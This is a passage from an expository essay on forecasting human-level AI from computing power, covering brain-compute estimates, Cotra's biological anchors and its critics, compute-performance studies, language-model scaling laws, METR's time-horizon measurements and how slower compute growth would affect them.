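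He does not treat this as strong evidence for a high requirement, partly because a more thorough search might find a smaller network that works. Predicting a system's behavior can also take more computing than matching what the system can do. For example, a forecaster may need a supercomputer to predict a hurricane, even though the hurricane cannot perform a supercomputer's calculations.

In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined how much computing it would take to emulate a brain, meaning to simulate its parts closely enough to reproduce the whole. Grace (2015), writing for the research project AI Impacts, lists the three levels of detail that participants in their workshop found most plausible. Simulating a network of spiking neurons would take 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, simulating the electrical behaviour inside each cell would take 10²², and including the cells' chemistry would take 10²⁵.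 The full range that Sandberg and Bostrom considered ran from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰, and the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) still calls the hardware requirements "radically uncertain". Some other way of obtaining a brain's abilities would probably take less computing than emulation.

Physics suggests an upper limit on how much computing the brain does. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, so the brain's energy supply limits how many bits it can erase in a second. In a related calculation in 1976, Moravec assumed the brain runs on 40 watts and found that this was about 100 million times the theoretical minimum for 40 trillion bits a second. His figures imply a ceiling of about 10²² bits a second. Carlsmith thinks the computing needed to do the brain's work is unlikely to exceed a limit of this kind, although he does not find the argument airtight.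 A simulation that needs 10²⁵ FLOP/s would presumably use most of its computing on physical detail that thinking does not require.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, put the brain's computation at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s, near the top of what Carlsmith considers likely. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly everything people can.) They are very uncertain, and give a one-in-five chance that AGI's needs differ from the brain's by a factor of more than 10,000. This high estimate, combined with their pessimism about chips, leads them to a 16% chance that running AGI becomes as cheap as hiring a person by 2043, the lowest of the ten probabilities they multiply together.

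Three recent works use figures near Carlsmith's. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, raises his 10¹⁵ by a factor of 10 to 100, on the grounds that the brain is highly efficient, and allows a further factor of 100 either way. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts 10¹⁵ unchanged. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10¹⁶, with a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷, and presents it as a convenient unit of measurement rather than a claim that this much computing would reproduce a mind. Because two of the three took their starting figure from Carlsmith, their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent estimates would be.

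Neuroscientists cannot yet tell which estimate is right. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and scientists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations, and a lack of computing power did not seem to be the main obstacle. More data may not be enough. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simple microprocessor, in which they could observe and alter everything, and still could not describe how it processed information. Carlsmith noticed that experts' answers depended heavily on whether they began with simple models and asked for evidence that more detail was necessary, or began with the brain's full complexity and asked for evidence that they could leave anything out.

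### What the disagreement does to the date

Moravec's 10¹⁴ is six orders of magnitude below the lower figure that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use. That is about 20 doublings, or 40 years if price-performance doubles every two years. The table shows how many years after Moravec's target each of the other estimates would be reached at that rate, counting one instruction as one FLOP. Grace's more careful conversion gives 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s for Moravec's estimate, which would add three or four years to every delay.

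| Estimate | FLOP/s | Delay after Moravec's target |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec (1998), from the retina | 10¹⁴ | – |
| Carlsmith, probably enough | 10¹⁵ | 7 years |
| Kurzweil, as Grace reports | 10¹⁶ | 13 years |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | 27 years |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | 10²⁰ to 10²¹ | 40 to 47 years |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrical detail | 10²² | 53 years |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, cell chemistry | 10²⁵ | 73 years |

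Even Carlsmith's plausible range, from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ floating-point operations per second, spans about 27 years of chip improvement, roughly the generation that the forecasts cover. Grace found that in 2015, an hour of brain-equivalent computing cost about $3 on Moravec's estimate and about $1 trillion on the highest of Sandberg and Bostrom's three.

### Running a mind and training one

These figures all cover running a finished mind. With current methods, engineers produce a finished program by training an artificial neural network, which means adjusting its internal numbers over a very large set of examples. The network has to run for each example, so training takes far more computing than a single use. Carlsmith mentions an image classifier that needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label one picture but took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times as much.

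Moravec was aware of the difference in 1998. He expected large factory computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own, to do the learning. Manufacturers would then copy the result into any number of cheap machines. He still based his date on the $1,000 computer inside the robot. At the same price per unit of computing power, the factory computer would cost only about $1 million, so on his assumptions its price would not have caused a delay.

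The computing needed to train a machine is measured in total operations (FLOP), while the computing needed to run a mind is measured in operations per second (FLOP/s). A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in its first thirty years, and training a machine to a similar level might take about as much. That is about ten times the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-3, the most advanced language model in 2020. But today's methods learn less efficiently than people do in many respects, so a machine may need much more experience than a child.

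### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, built the best-known forecast of this kind around training. Her employer had asked her to estimate when human-level AI would arrive, according to *Biological Anchors*, an explainer by the blogger Scott Alexander. Her 2020 report compares the training compute that such a system would need with the amount a developer could afford, year by year. The amount needed falls as methods improve, and the affordable amount rises as chips get cheaper and budgets grow. At constant rates, this gives a formula much like Moravec's:

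wait = log(R / C) / log(g)

Here R is the training compute required with the methods of 2020, C is the largest amount used so far, and g is the yearly growth factor of effective compute, which is the product of the gains from cheaper chips, larger budgets and better methods. Training turns computing and data into programs that nobody would know how to write by hand, so the compute required for training includes some of the difficulty of finding the program. Cotra's approach therefore addresses part of the objection to premise 4.

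Nobody knows R, so Cotra took a weighted average of several guesses, which she called biological anchors. One anchor is the computing a brain does while a person grows up. Another is the computing done by the nervous systems of all animals over the course of evolution, more than 10⁴⁰ operations. A third assumes a network that holds about as much information as the human genome. She gave most of the weight to networks of roughly brain size, trained with current methods. For these she varied the horizon, the length of task the system has to learn to plan, from seconds to years. Longer tasks make each training example longer, so each example takes more computing.

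According to the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, Cotra gave about even odds that 10³⁵ FLOP would be enough to train transformative AI with the methods of 2020. Training GPT-3 had taken about 10²³ FLOP, a trillionth as much. Cotra's median date for transformative AI was in the early 2050s.

### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, thought that this method could not produce a date. He argued that brains and AI systems use computing so differently that the amount one uses is no useful guide to the amount the other needs. A brain also runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict when AI will arrive from when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. He expected new kinds of AI methods to change how much computing AI needs by amounts that no one could predict from a trend. Many people were looking for such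 methods, so he thought one would probably be found before the 2050s.

Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI's future, replied that computing is still the best input to forecast from. The computing used for AI had grown by many orders of magnitude and the research workforce by only a few, and in his view the evidence showed that computing explained more of the progress. The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy objected that some old methods never catch up with newer ones, however much computing they use. She doubted that anyone could scale up a 1960s chatbot to compete with GPT-3.

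Mark Xu, who also took part in the discussion, suggested a way to reconcile these points. Each method improves with more computing up to some limit, and researchers then find another method that can use more. Kosoy thought this would justify treating the brain's computing as an upper bound on what machines need. Machines would match the brain once they had as much computing, or sooner if evolution had not found the best available method. But Xu's account does not support the anchor that received most of the weight in Cotra's forecast. A brain-sized network trained by the methods of 2020 might stop improving before it reached human ability, and whatever method replaced those could need an entirely different amount of computing.

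Kosoy's upper bound depends on researchers finding methods as good as evolution's. The amount of computing in a brain does not show how long that search will take.

### Which of Cotra's inputs proved wrong

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander revisited the forecast, drawing on John Crox's 2025 review of Tom Davidson's 2023 update to it. Davidson's version, which allowed for AI speeding up its own development, had a median of 2043. Cotra and Davidson forecast spending and the price of computing fairly accurately. Training runs also got longer, which they had not accounted for, so training compute grew somewhat faster than they forecast. Their serious error was underestimating algorithmic progress, the yearly fall in the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance. They assumed gains of about 30% a year, while Epoch AI's data gave 200%, a threefold improvement.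 Overall, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold.

Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image classifiers, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that the best method of 2019 needed 44 times less training compute than a 2012 system to reach the same accuracy, which means the requirement halved about every 16 months. Cotra chose a slower rate because researchers had been working directly on a narrow, well-defined benchmark, and she expected broader abilities to improve more slowly. They seem to have improved faster. According to Alexander, later research found that methods improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the simple gains. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this input than on her other main ones.

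Even the corrected figure is uncertain. The threefold rate comes from data that end in 2023. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the training compute needed to match an existing level of ability fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025.

The predicted date depends heavily on how fast effective compute grows. At a constant rate, growing by twelve orders of magnitude takes about 22 years if effective compute increases 3.6-fold a year, but about 12 years if it increases 10.7-fold. When Crox put Epoch AI's rates into Davidson's model, the model gave a date of 2030.

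Alexander concludes that the anchors mattered little. Keeping only the one he finds most plausible, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the forecast, because the higher and lower anchors roughly cancel out. He thinks the shortest horizon has already failed, since current systems can do most tasks that take a person seconds but have not reached general human ability. But the requirement as a whole is still untested, because nobody has built the system that Cotra's report is about. Alexander supports the corrected date by pointing out that it matches what other forecasters now expect, but their forecasts could also be wrong.

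Alexander thinks Yudkowsky was partly right. Most forecasters now expect AGI before the 2050s, as Yudkowsky did, but as of 2026 Alexander sees no new kind of method that has overturned the trends. The closest was a change around 2024, when developers began letting models use much more inference compute to work through a problem before answering. Alexander thinks that change is too small to count, but it let a model of a given size do more, which weakened the link between training compute and ability that Cotra's calculation depends on.

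Two earlier critics had identified this weakness. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that an elaborate model could depend on one or two poorly supported inputs, and briefly mentioned algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, called the forecast overconfident because it used single fixed values for the rates at which chips and methods improve. In Cotra's model, the probability of a date as early as today's median forecast was less than 10%.

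How much the brain estimate matters depends on how fast effective compute grows. Growth of 10.7-fold a year would close the millionfold gap between Moravec's estimate and that of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders in less than six years. If budgets stopped growing but chips still improved 1.5-fold a year and methods improved threefold, closing the gap would take about nine years. If only chips improved, it would take between 30 and 40 years, and a forecaster would again need to know how much computing a brain does.

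## What additional computing buys

The argument's third premise is that performance rises with computing. Unless it does, knowing when machines will match the brain's computing is not useful. A forecaster also needs to know how steeply performance rises. Game-playing programs are a good place to start, because they can use any amount of computing on a single move, and records of their play go back to the 1950s.

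### Looking ahead in chess and Go

A chess program chooses a move by trying out its own possibilities, then the opponent's replies, then its answers to those. If each step offers b choices, looking d steps ahead means examining b^d positions. With ten choices at each step, that is 10,000 positions at four steps and a million at six. A machine S times as fast can look further ahead by

extra steps = log S / log b

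With b = 10, a machine a thousand times as fast gains three steps. If chip speed doubles every two years, that speedup takes about twenty years.

The gain is smaller in games with more choices. A chess player has 20 possible first moves and a Go player about 360, so in Go the same speed-up adds barely more than one step. Programmers can gain more depth by reducing b. A rule that safely ignores seven of every ten moves more than doubles the depth a program reaches on the same machine. Without such a rule, getting from six steps to twelve would take a machine a million times as fast.

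Deep Blue examined 200 million chess positions a second on 480 specialised processors. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) estimate that AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used roughly 7,500 times as much computing as Deep Blue, with 75 times as many processors, each about 100 times as good. The processor count is a guess, because they assumed 16 processors per modern chip and think the true number may be much larger.

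In Go, 7,500 times the computing lets a brute-force search look only a move and a half further ahead, so deeper search of this kind cannot explain AlphaGo's win. Its designers used the computing to run a method, introduced to Go in 2006, that samples promising lines of play rather than examining every branch, along with neural networks they had trained to judge positions. Counted in doublings, only about half of the 7,500-fold increase came from better chips, and the rest came from using more chips.

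### Five fields over several decades

Thompson and colleagues collected records of performance and computing in five fields. Their chess data came from games between programs and people up to 2006, and then from the World Computer Chess Championship, because the best programs had become too strong for human opponents. They compared temperature forecasts from NOAA, the US government's weather agency, with the actual temperatures. Their protein-folding data came from a contest that scores predicted shapes from 0 to 100 by how closely they match measured ones. For oil exploration, they used the share of BP's exploratory offshore wells that were not dry.

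| Field | Observations | Gain from ten times the computing | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Weather, 3 to 7 days ahead | 18 to 22 | error smaller by about 0.3°F | 73% to 94% |
| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 33 | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% |

Elo ratings measure a player's strength from results. Someone rated 242 points above an opponent can expect to score about 80% in a long match.

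The evidence in the last two rows is weak. About 200 papers on protein folding gave enough information to estimate the computing used by only five systems. For oil, Thompson and colleagues planned to study four companies but dropped two for lack of data and a third because its figures looked implausible, leaving only BP. The BP result also holds only after they remove an opposite trend, in which wells got harder to find each year as drillers used up the easy sites.

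In all five fields, multiplying computing by the same factor produces roughly the same gain. A chess program gains 242 Elo points from ten times the computing, whether it starts on a slow machine or a fast one. Steady progress therefore requires exponential growth in computing. Chess programs used 38% more computing each year on average and gained 37.6 Elo points a year. Since log₁₀ 1.38 is about 0.14, the extra computing accounts for 0.14 × 242, or about 34 of those points, which leaves fewer than four a year for everything else.

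Using ten times as much computing for each gain of 242 chess rating points is affordable while chips get cheaper. If the price of an operation stopped falling, each further 242 points would cost ten times as much as the last. Even with falling prices, spending on chess hardware rose until Deep Blue's matches against Kasparov in 1996 and 1997. It fell afterwards, once programmers preferred cheaper machines to stronger ones.

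### Whether the computing or the methods did it

Thompson and colleagues say that computing explains 49% to 94% of the improvement. These percentages measure how closely performance follows a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of computing, not how much credit belongs to chips rather than ideas. Anything else that improved steadily over the same decades would follow that line too. NOAA's computing grew so regularly that the calendar year alone accounts for 98% of its variation on a logarithmic scale. It is therefore hard to separate the effect of faster computers from that of better satellites or better equations using the weather records. The researchers partly accept this, saying that their figure for computing covers "implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it".

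When two series both rise over time, a standard test of their relationship is to compare changes instead of levels. If computing drives performance, programs with large increases in computing should also show large increases in strength. Thompson and colleagues ran this test and found that the effect in Go held up fairly well, at 209 Elo points for each tenfold increase in computing. In chess it fell to 93 points, and changes in computing explained only 3% of the variation. In weather prediction, the effect remained statistically significant only for forecasts three days ahead. Thompson and colleagues argue that the test is too strict because it requires new hardware to help at once, when programmers may need years to make full use of it.

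The paper treats experiments as stronger evidence than the historical record. NOAA, for example, can test how much a computer twice as fast would improve its forecasts by running a one-hour calculation for two hours and comparing the results. When Deep Blue's team planned their hardware, they expected each tenfold increase in speed to add about 200 Elo points, which is close to the 242 in the historical record. Faster hardware therefore probably accounts for much of the improvement in computer chess.

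In protein folding, by contrast, most of the improvement must have come from new methods that could use the extra computing. The group behind Rosetta@home, a project that borrows volunteers' computers, gave the same software more computing to generate more candidate shapes for each protein. On the hardest proteins, a tenfold increase raised the score by 0.3 points out of 100 according to the regression that Thompson and colleagues report, although their text describes the gain as 3%. Either figure is less than half of the 6.7 points they found when comparing different systems over the years.

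In chess, ideas account for more than the 12% that the figures don't attribute to computing. Thompson and colleagues cite a test which found that a modern chess program running on a single desktop processor from 1994 would play at Kasparov's level. If programmers had known the program's methods then, they could have beaten him several years earlier with a tiny fraction of Deep Blue's hardware.

### Scaling laws

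Neural networks allow a cleaner test because researchers can train the same kind of model many times with different amounts of computing. A scaling law is a formula fitted to the results. For a language model, it usually predicts the loss, a measure of how badly the model guesses the next token (a word or word fragment) in text it has not seen. In the simplest form, loss is proportional to C^(−a), where C is training compute. Each doubling of compute multiplies the loss by 2^(−a), so halving the loss takes 1/a doublings.

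In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) fitted such curves to models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. They found smooth trends over more than six orders of magnitude. The shape of the network hardly mattered, and making it 40 times as wide for its depth changed the loss by only a few per cent. For training compute they estimated an exponent of about 0.05, so halving the loss takes 20 doublings, or about a million times the computing. That would take 40 years if computing doubled every two years, as price-performance roughly does, and 10 years if it doubled every six months, as training compute roughly has since 2010.

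Later work changed how researchers spend computing and how they write the formula. Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any increase into larger models and relatively little into more text. But after training more than 400 models, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. They tested this with Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, against Gopher, which had 280 billion. Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text and outperformed Gopher on a large range of tasks, although both took the same amount of computing to train.

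Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, traced much of the disagreement to how parameters were counted. A language model stores a table of numbers representing its vocabulary, and Kaplan and colleagues had left this table out of their count. Barkeshli and colleagues reproduced both recommendations with very small networks by counting parameters with and without the table.

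The other revision matters more to a forecast. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model would make some errors. Kaplan and colleagues noted that their curve would have to flatten eventually, but their formula had no floor. Hoffmann and colleagues included one:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the training text, and E is the loss that remains however large N and D become. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from a published chart and found that the original fit was poor, partly because the fitting software had stopped too early. Their corrected values are E = 1.82, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. With the best split between parameters and tokens, the loss above E falls roughly as C^(−0.18). Barkeshli and colleagues fitted the same data by a different method and got an exponent of −0.16.

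These exponents are more than three times as large as the early one, but they apply only to the loss above the floor. Halving that part takes about six doublings of computing, which is twelve years if computing doubles every two years and three years if it doubles every six months. By the corrected formula, a model of Chinchilla's size trained on 20 tokens of text per parameter has a total loss of about 1.97, of which 1.82 is floor, so the total can never fall by half. A thousand times the computing would lower it to about 1.86, a fall of less than 6%. The early formula predicts a fall of 29%.

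The importance of a 6% fall in loss depends on which predictions improved. Kaplan and colleagues chose language partly because people can express most reasoning tasks in it, and predicting the next line of a proof requires some grasp of the proof. But the loss is an average over all the text, most of which is routine. A model could gain an important but rarely used ability with almost no change in average loss, so a forecaster cannot determine from a loss curve when a machine will solve unfamiliar problems.

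### How far a scaling law reaches

Developers use scaling laws to plan training runs much larger than those they have tried, and a 25-year forecast has to extrapolate much further. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) tested how tightly the data constrain such extrapolations. For four published sets of training runs, it found curves that matched the results at least as well as the standard fit, and extended them to 300 times the largest amount of computing in each set. The curves' estimates of the computing needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. At a two-year doubling time, those factors correspond to about eight to fourteen years.

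Some of this spread arises because the fitting software often missed the best available curve. Better software would narrow the spread but not always remove it. On an artificial data set, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two curves that were both within 1% of the best possible fit but still differed by a factor of 75.

The exponents also vary with the task and the training method. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, treats a scaling law as a local description of experiments. Barkeshli and colleagues trained small networks on artificial text in which each word depended only on the one before it, and doubling the number of parameters cut the loss above the floor nearly in half. With real text, the same reduction required multiplying the parameters by about four. With a more conventional network setup, it required multiplying them by about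 seven, though they call this last comparison preliminary. If it holds for large models, better methods not only lower the loss at a given scale but also increase the improvement from each further doubling of computing.

### Computing spent on the answer

Computing can be used after training as well as during it. A chess program does most of its computing during the game, and language models now also use a good deal of inference compute on each problem. How much the extra computing helps depends heavily on whether anyone can check the results.

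Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, the attempts are independent, and a checker can recognise a correct answer. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

where p is the chance on a single attempt. With p at 1%, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance of success and three hundred give 95%. If the chance on each attempt is one in a million, even odds take about 700,000 attempts. If the model has no route to the answer at all, more attempts buy nothing. Without a checker, the correct answer may sit unnoticed among the wrong ones. So inference compute helps most with mathematics and programming, where checking is often cheap, and the calculation gives less reason to expect large gains on open-ended work.

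AI models improved greatly after developers let them use more inference compute, but developers also changed the training at the same time, so comparing successive models cannot isolate the effect of the extra inference compute. The economic model *GATE* assumes that more training compute and more inference compute both let AI take over a larger share of tasks, so it provides no evidence about the size of that effect.

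METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, compared what people and AI agents achieve for the same spending, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* (2026). The spending included the agents' running costs and the computing for their experiments. The task was a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. By METR's rough estimate, people spend about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. Six AI models each had up to $10,000 per run, enough for a gain of about 4% at the human rate. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while two older models made no real progress.

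The agents were more cost-effective than people only for small improvements, up to $3,300 for the best agent. Beyond that, the same money achieved more when spent on people. METR has previously seen agents do well on small budgets and fall behind as budgets and difficulty grow. The contest is a hard case, since people had already cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two, and one contest cannot establish a general rate of return. But the result is evidence against assuming that a model can do anything if it runs for long enough.

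### Time horizons

Because loss is hard to interpret, many forecasters now use the time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person takes. METR timed people on software and research tasks lasting from one second to 16 hours, then gave the same tasks to AI models. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR ran each model about eight times per task and fitted a curve that relates its chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

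METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster from 2024. Most of the figures below come from Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. The figure for o3 comes from METR's own paper, the figure for Claude Opus 4.5 from *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* (The Decoder), and the figure for Claude Mythos Preview from *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!).

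| Model | Year | 50% time horizon | Doublings since GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 4 minutes | 3.0 |
| o1 | 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 |
| o3 | 2025 | 110 minutes | 7.8 |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3 hours | 8.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 9.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 12 hours | 10.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | about 16 hours | 10.9 |

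The most recent estimates are very uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and few remained that could show its limits. From o1 in December 2024 to Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the horizon doubled every three and a half months if the central estimate is right. It doubled about every five months if the low end of the interval is right, and about every two if the high end is. The figure for Mythos Preview lies at the upper edge of what the tasks can measure. The method seems fairly stable for earlier models. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 of them on a new set of tasks, most results fell within the old margins of error.

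A model that succeeds half the time on four-hour tasks is unreliable at them. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon drops from nearly five hours to 27 minutes when the required success rate rises from 50% to 80%. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes this objection in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, and adds that the chart does not show where the gains came from. He thinks many recent gains came more from connecting models to conventional software, such as programs that run and check code, than from making models larger. If so, a rising horizon is weaker evidence of what additional computing achieves than it appears to be.

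The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that a computer can score all of them automatically, that none involves working with other agents, and that few penalise mistakes. He also criticises the small and unrepresentative group of people whose times set the scale. METR acknowledges that the tasks are artificial. It has tried to estimate horizons for other kinds of work, including driving and operating a computer's on-screen controls, but cautions in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) that much of the data is less robust.

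In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares forecasts based on METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own staff's use of AI. He finds that models handle much shorter tasks in real research work than on the benchmark. He also reports that the length of task models could complete inside OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. A few months at one company cannot establish a long-run rate, but the data come from the work that forecasters care about. They suggest that METR's chart overstates how long a task models can handle, and possibly how fast that length is growing.

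### Linear or exponential

Thompson and colleagues found that exponential growth in computing gave linear gains, whereas METR found exponential gains over the same kind of growth. Much of the difference comes from how they measured gains. In the table above, the horizon grew by about seven hours from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, more than all the earlier models' gains combined. In the last column, the same increase is 1.3 doublings, less than half the increase from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

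Elo ratings work like the last column. Their scale is logarithmic, and a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A gain of 242 points therefore multiplies a program's odds against a given opponent by four. Thompson and colleagues see a straight line in the ratings, but plotting the odds from the same records would show chess programs improving exponentially.

Neither hours nor doublings are the right scale for every purpose. An employer may care about hours of work, while a researcher may find that each doubling of task length adds about as much difficulty as the one before. A dated prediction has to name a level, such as tasks that take a person a year, and the machine reaches that level on the same day whichever scale the forecaster uses. But the scale affects how close the level looks. The gap between 16 hours and a working year of 2,000 hours is 1,984 hours, or about seven doublings.

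### What happens if computing slows

At METR's rate of one doubling every seven months, seven doublings take about four years. But that rate comes from a period of unusually fast growth in computing. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) examine how the time horizon would change if that growth slowed, as limits on spending suggest it will.

They assume that the horizon depends only on effective compute, that better methods come from experiments, and that experiments need computing:

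dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A stands for the quality of the methods and E for the computing that researchers spend on experiments. The exponent λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Over time, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If training and experiments keep the same shares of the total,

growth of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of computing

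where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and methods stay the same. Horizons and computing both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which in this model means that γ was constant. The growth of the horizon is then proportional to the growth of computing, and if one halves, so does the other.

To test whether γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues looked at two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Each family contains models of several sizes trained with essentially the same methods. If the theory is right, plotting the logarithm of the horizon against the logarithm of training compute should give straight lines with the same slope for both families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, and 95% after correcting for some models having too little training text for their size. The lines covered about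 four orders of magnitude, but they flattened slightly at the top, and the researchers inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks instead of measuring them. They call the result consistent with the theory but not decisive.

The slope was about 0.45, so with fixed methods, doubling the horizon takes about 4.6 times the training compute. If budgets stayed flat and price-performance doubled every two years, better chips alone would double the horizon every 4.4 years, and the seven doublings to a working year would take about 31 years. If the cheaper computing also improved methods through experiments, at the strength the researchers use for OpenAI (λ/β of about 0.95), the seven doublings would take about 16 years. Both estimates are rough because they rest on only two model families. But the gap between 31 years and the four years expected at the recent pace gives an idea of how much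 of that pace depends on larger budgets and better methods.

Whitfill and colleagues based their own forecast on press reports of OpenAI's projected spending on computing, which show growth slowing from about 2028. Compared with the old trend, the slowdown would delay a one-month horizon at 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033, and the same horizon at 80% reliability by seven years. Longer tasks and higher reliability are delayed more because a larger share of the remaining progress falls in the slow period. When the researchers allowed for the flattening in their data, the delay for a one-week horizon rose from two years to seven.

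Two series that grew steadily together cannot show what happens when one of them slows. The result therefore depends on the assumed link between computing and methods. The formula leaves out labour, so it excludes what the paper calls a software-only singularity, in which AI systems do the research themselves and improve their own methods faster and faster without extra chips. Adding human researchers to the formula changes little. The paper estimates that halving the growth of computing would then cut the growth of the horizon by 45% instead of 50%. Adding AI researchers might change the result a great deal, because their number and skill could grow much faster than a company's staff.

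Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes METR's findings from November 2026, which followed eleven weeks of examining internal data at Anthropic. METR found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast on well-defined tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true multiple could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. METR was confident that faster growth in computing had not caused the acceleration, and very tentatively attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI in research.

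Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the change is clear only when one includes the company's unreleased models. If the finding is right, progress at one company has already been faster than a strict proportionality between horizons and computing would predict. Progress still depends on chips, because Anthropic's researchers use AI mainly as an assistant, and those assistants run on inference compute, which Whitfill and colleagues left out of their measure of computing.

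## Whether programs improve as machines do

The fourth premise holds that suitable programs arrive soon after the machines that can run them. John McCarthy, who directed the laboratory where Moravec worked, immediately disputed it in a page of notes, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He saw no guarantee that the field's current ideas would produce human-level intelligence or vision even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec thought necessary. He also believed that the computers of 1976 could reach human-level intelligence, and perhaps human-level vision, with good enough programs. If both claims are right, nobody can predict the date of human-level AI from the growth of hardware. But McCarthy conceded that the shortest path to AI might well include the millionfold increase Moravec wanted.

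McCarthy called it "simply false" that researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems. He argued from Moravec's own figures, by which a PDP-10 would need about 160,000 seconds, nearly two days, to process one picture as fully as human vision does, and the newer KL-10 about nine hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so if a brute-force solution existed, he should have been able to demonstrate it on a single picture. Although a robot needs a fast computer to catch a ball, a slow one is enough to recognise a cup if it can run overnight.

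This argument leaves out the computation needed to train a vision program. A computer doing a million operations a second could label a picture with Carlsmith's image classifier in under three hours, if its memory could hold the program. McCarthy was therefore right that the machines of his day were fast enough to run a good vision program on one picture. But training that classifier on the same computer would have taken more than 300,000 years. A gifted programmer might in principle have written an equally good program by hand, though nobody has.

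### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Moravec later blamed AI's slow progress on its researchers' computers, which stayed near 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990. Three decades of poor results were therefore weak evidence against his thesis, since hardly anyone had tested it on faster machines. AI programs got those machines in the 1990s. "Suddenly machines are reading text, recognizing speech", he wrote, and robots were driving themselves across the country. Some of the ideas were older but had needed faster hardware. The dictation programs of the 1990s, for example, relied on statistical methods that researchers had begun applying to speech in the 1970s.

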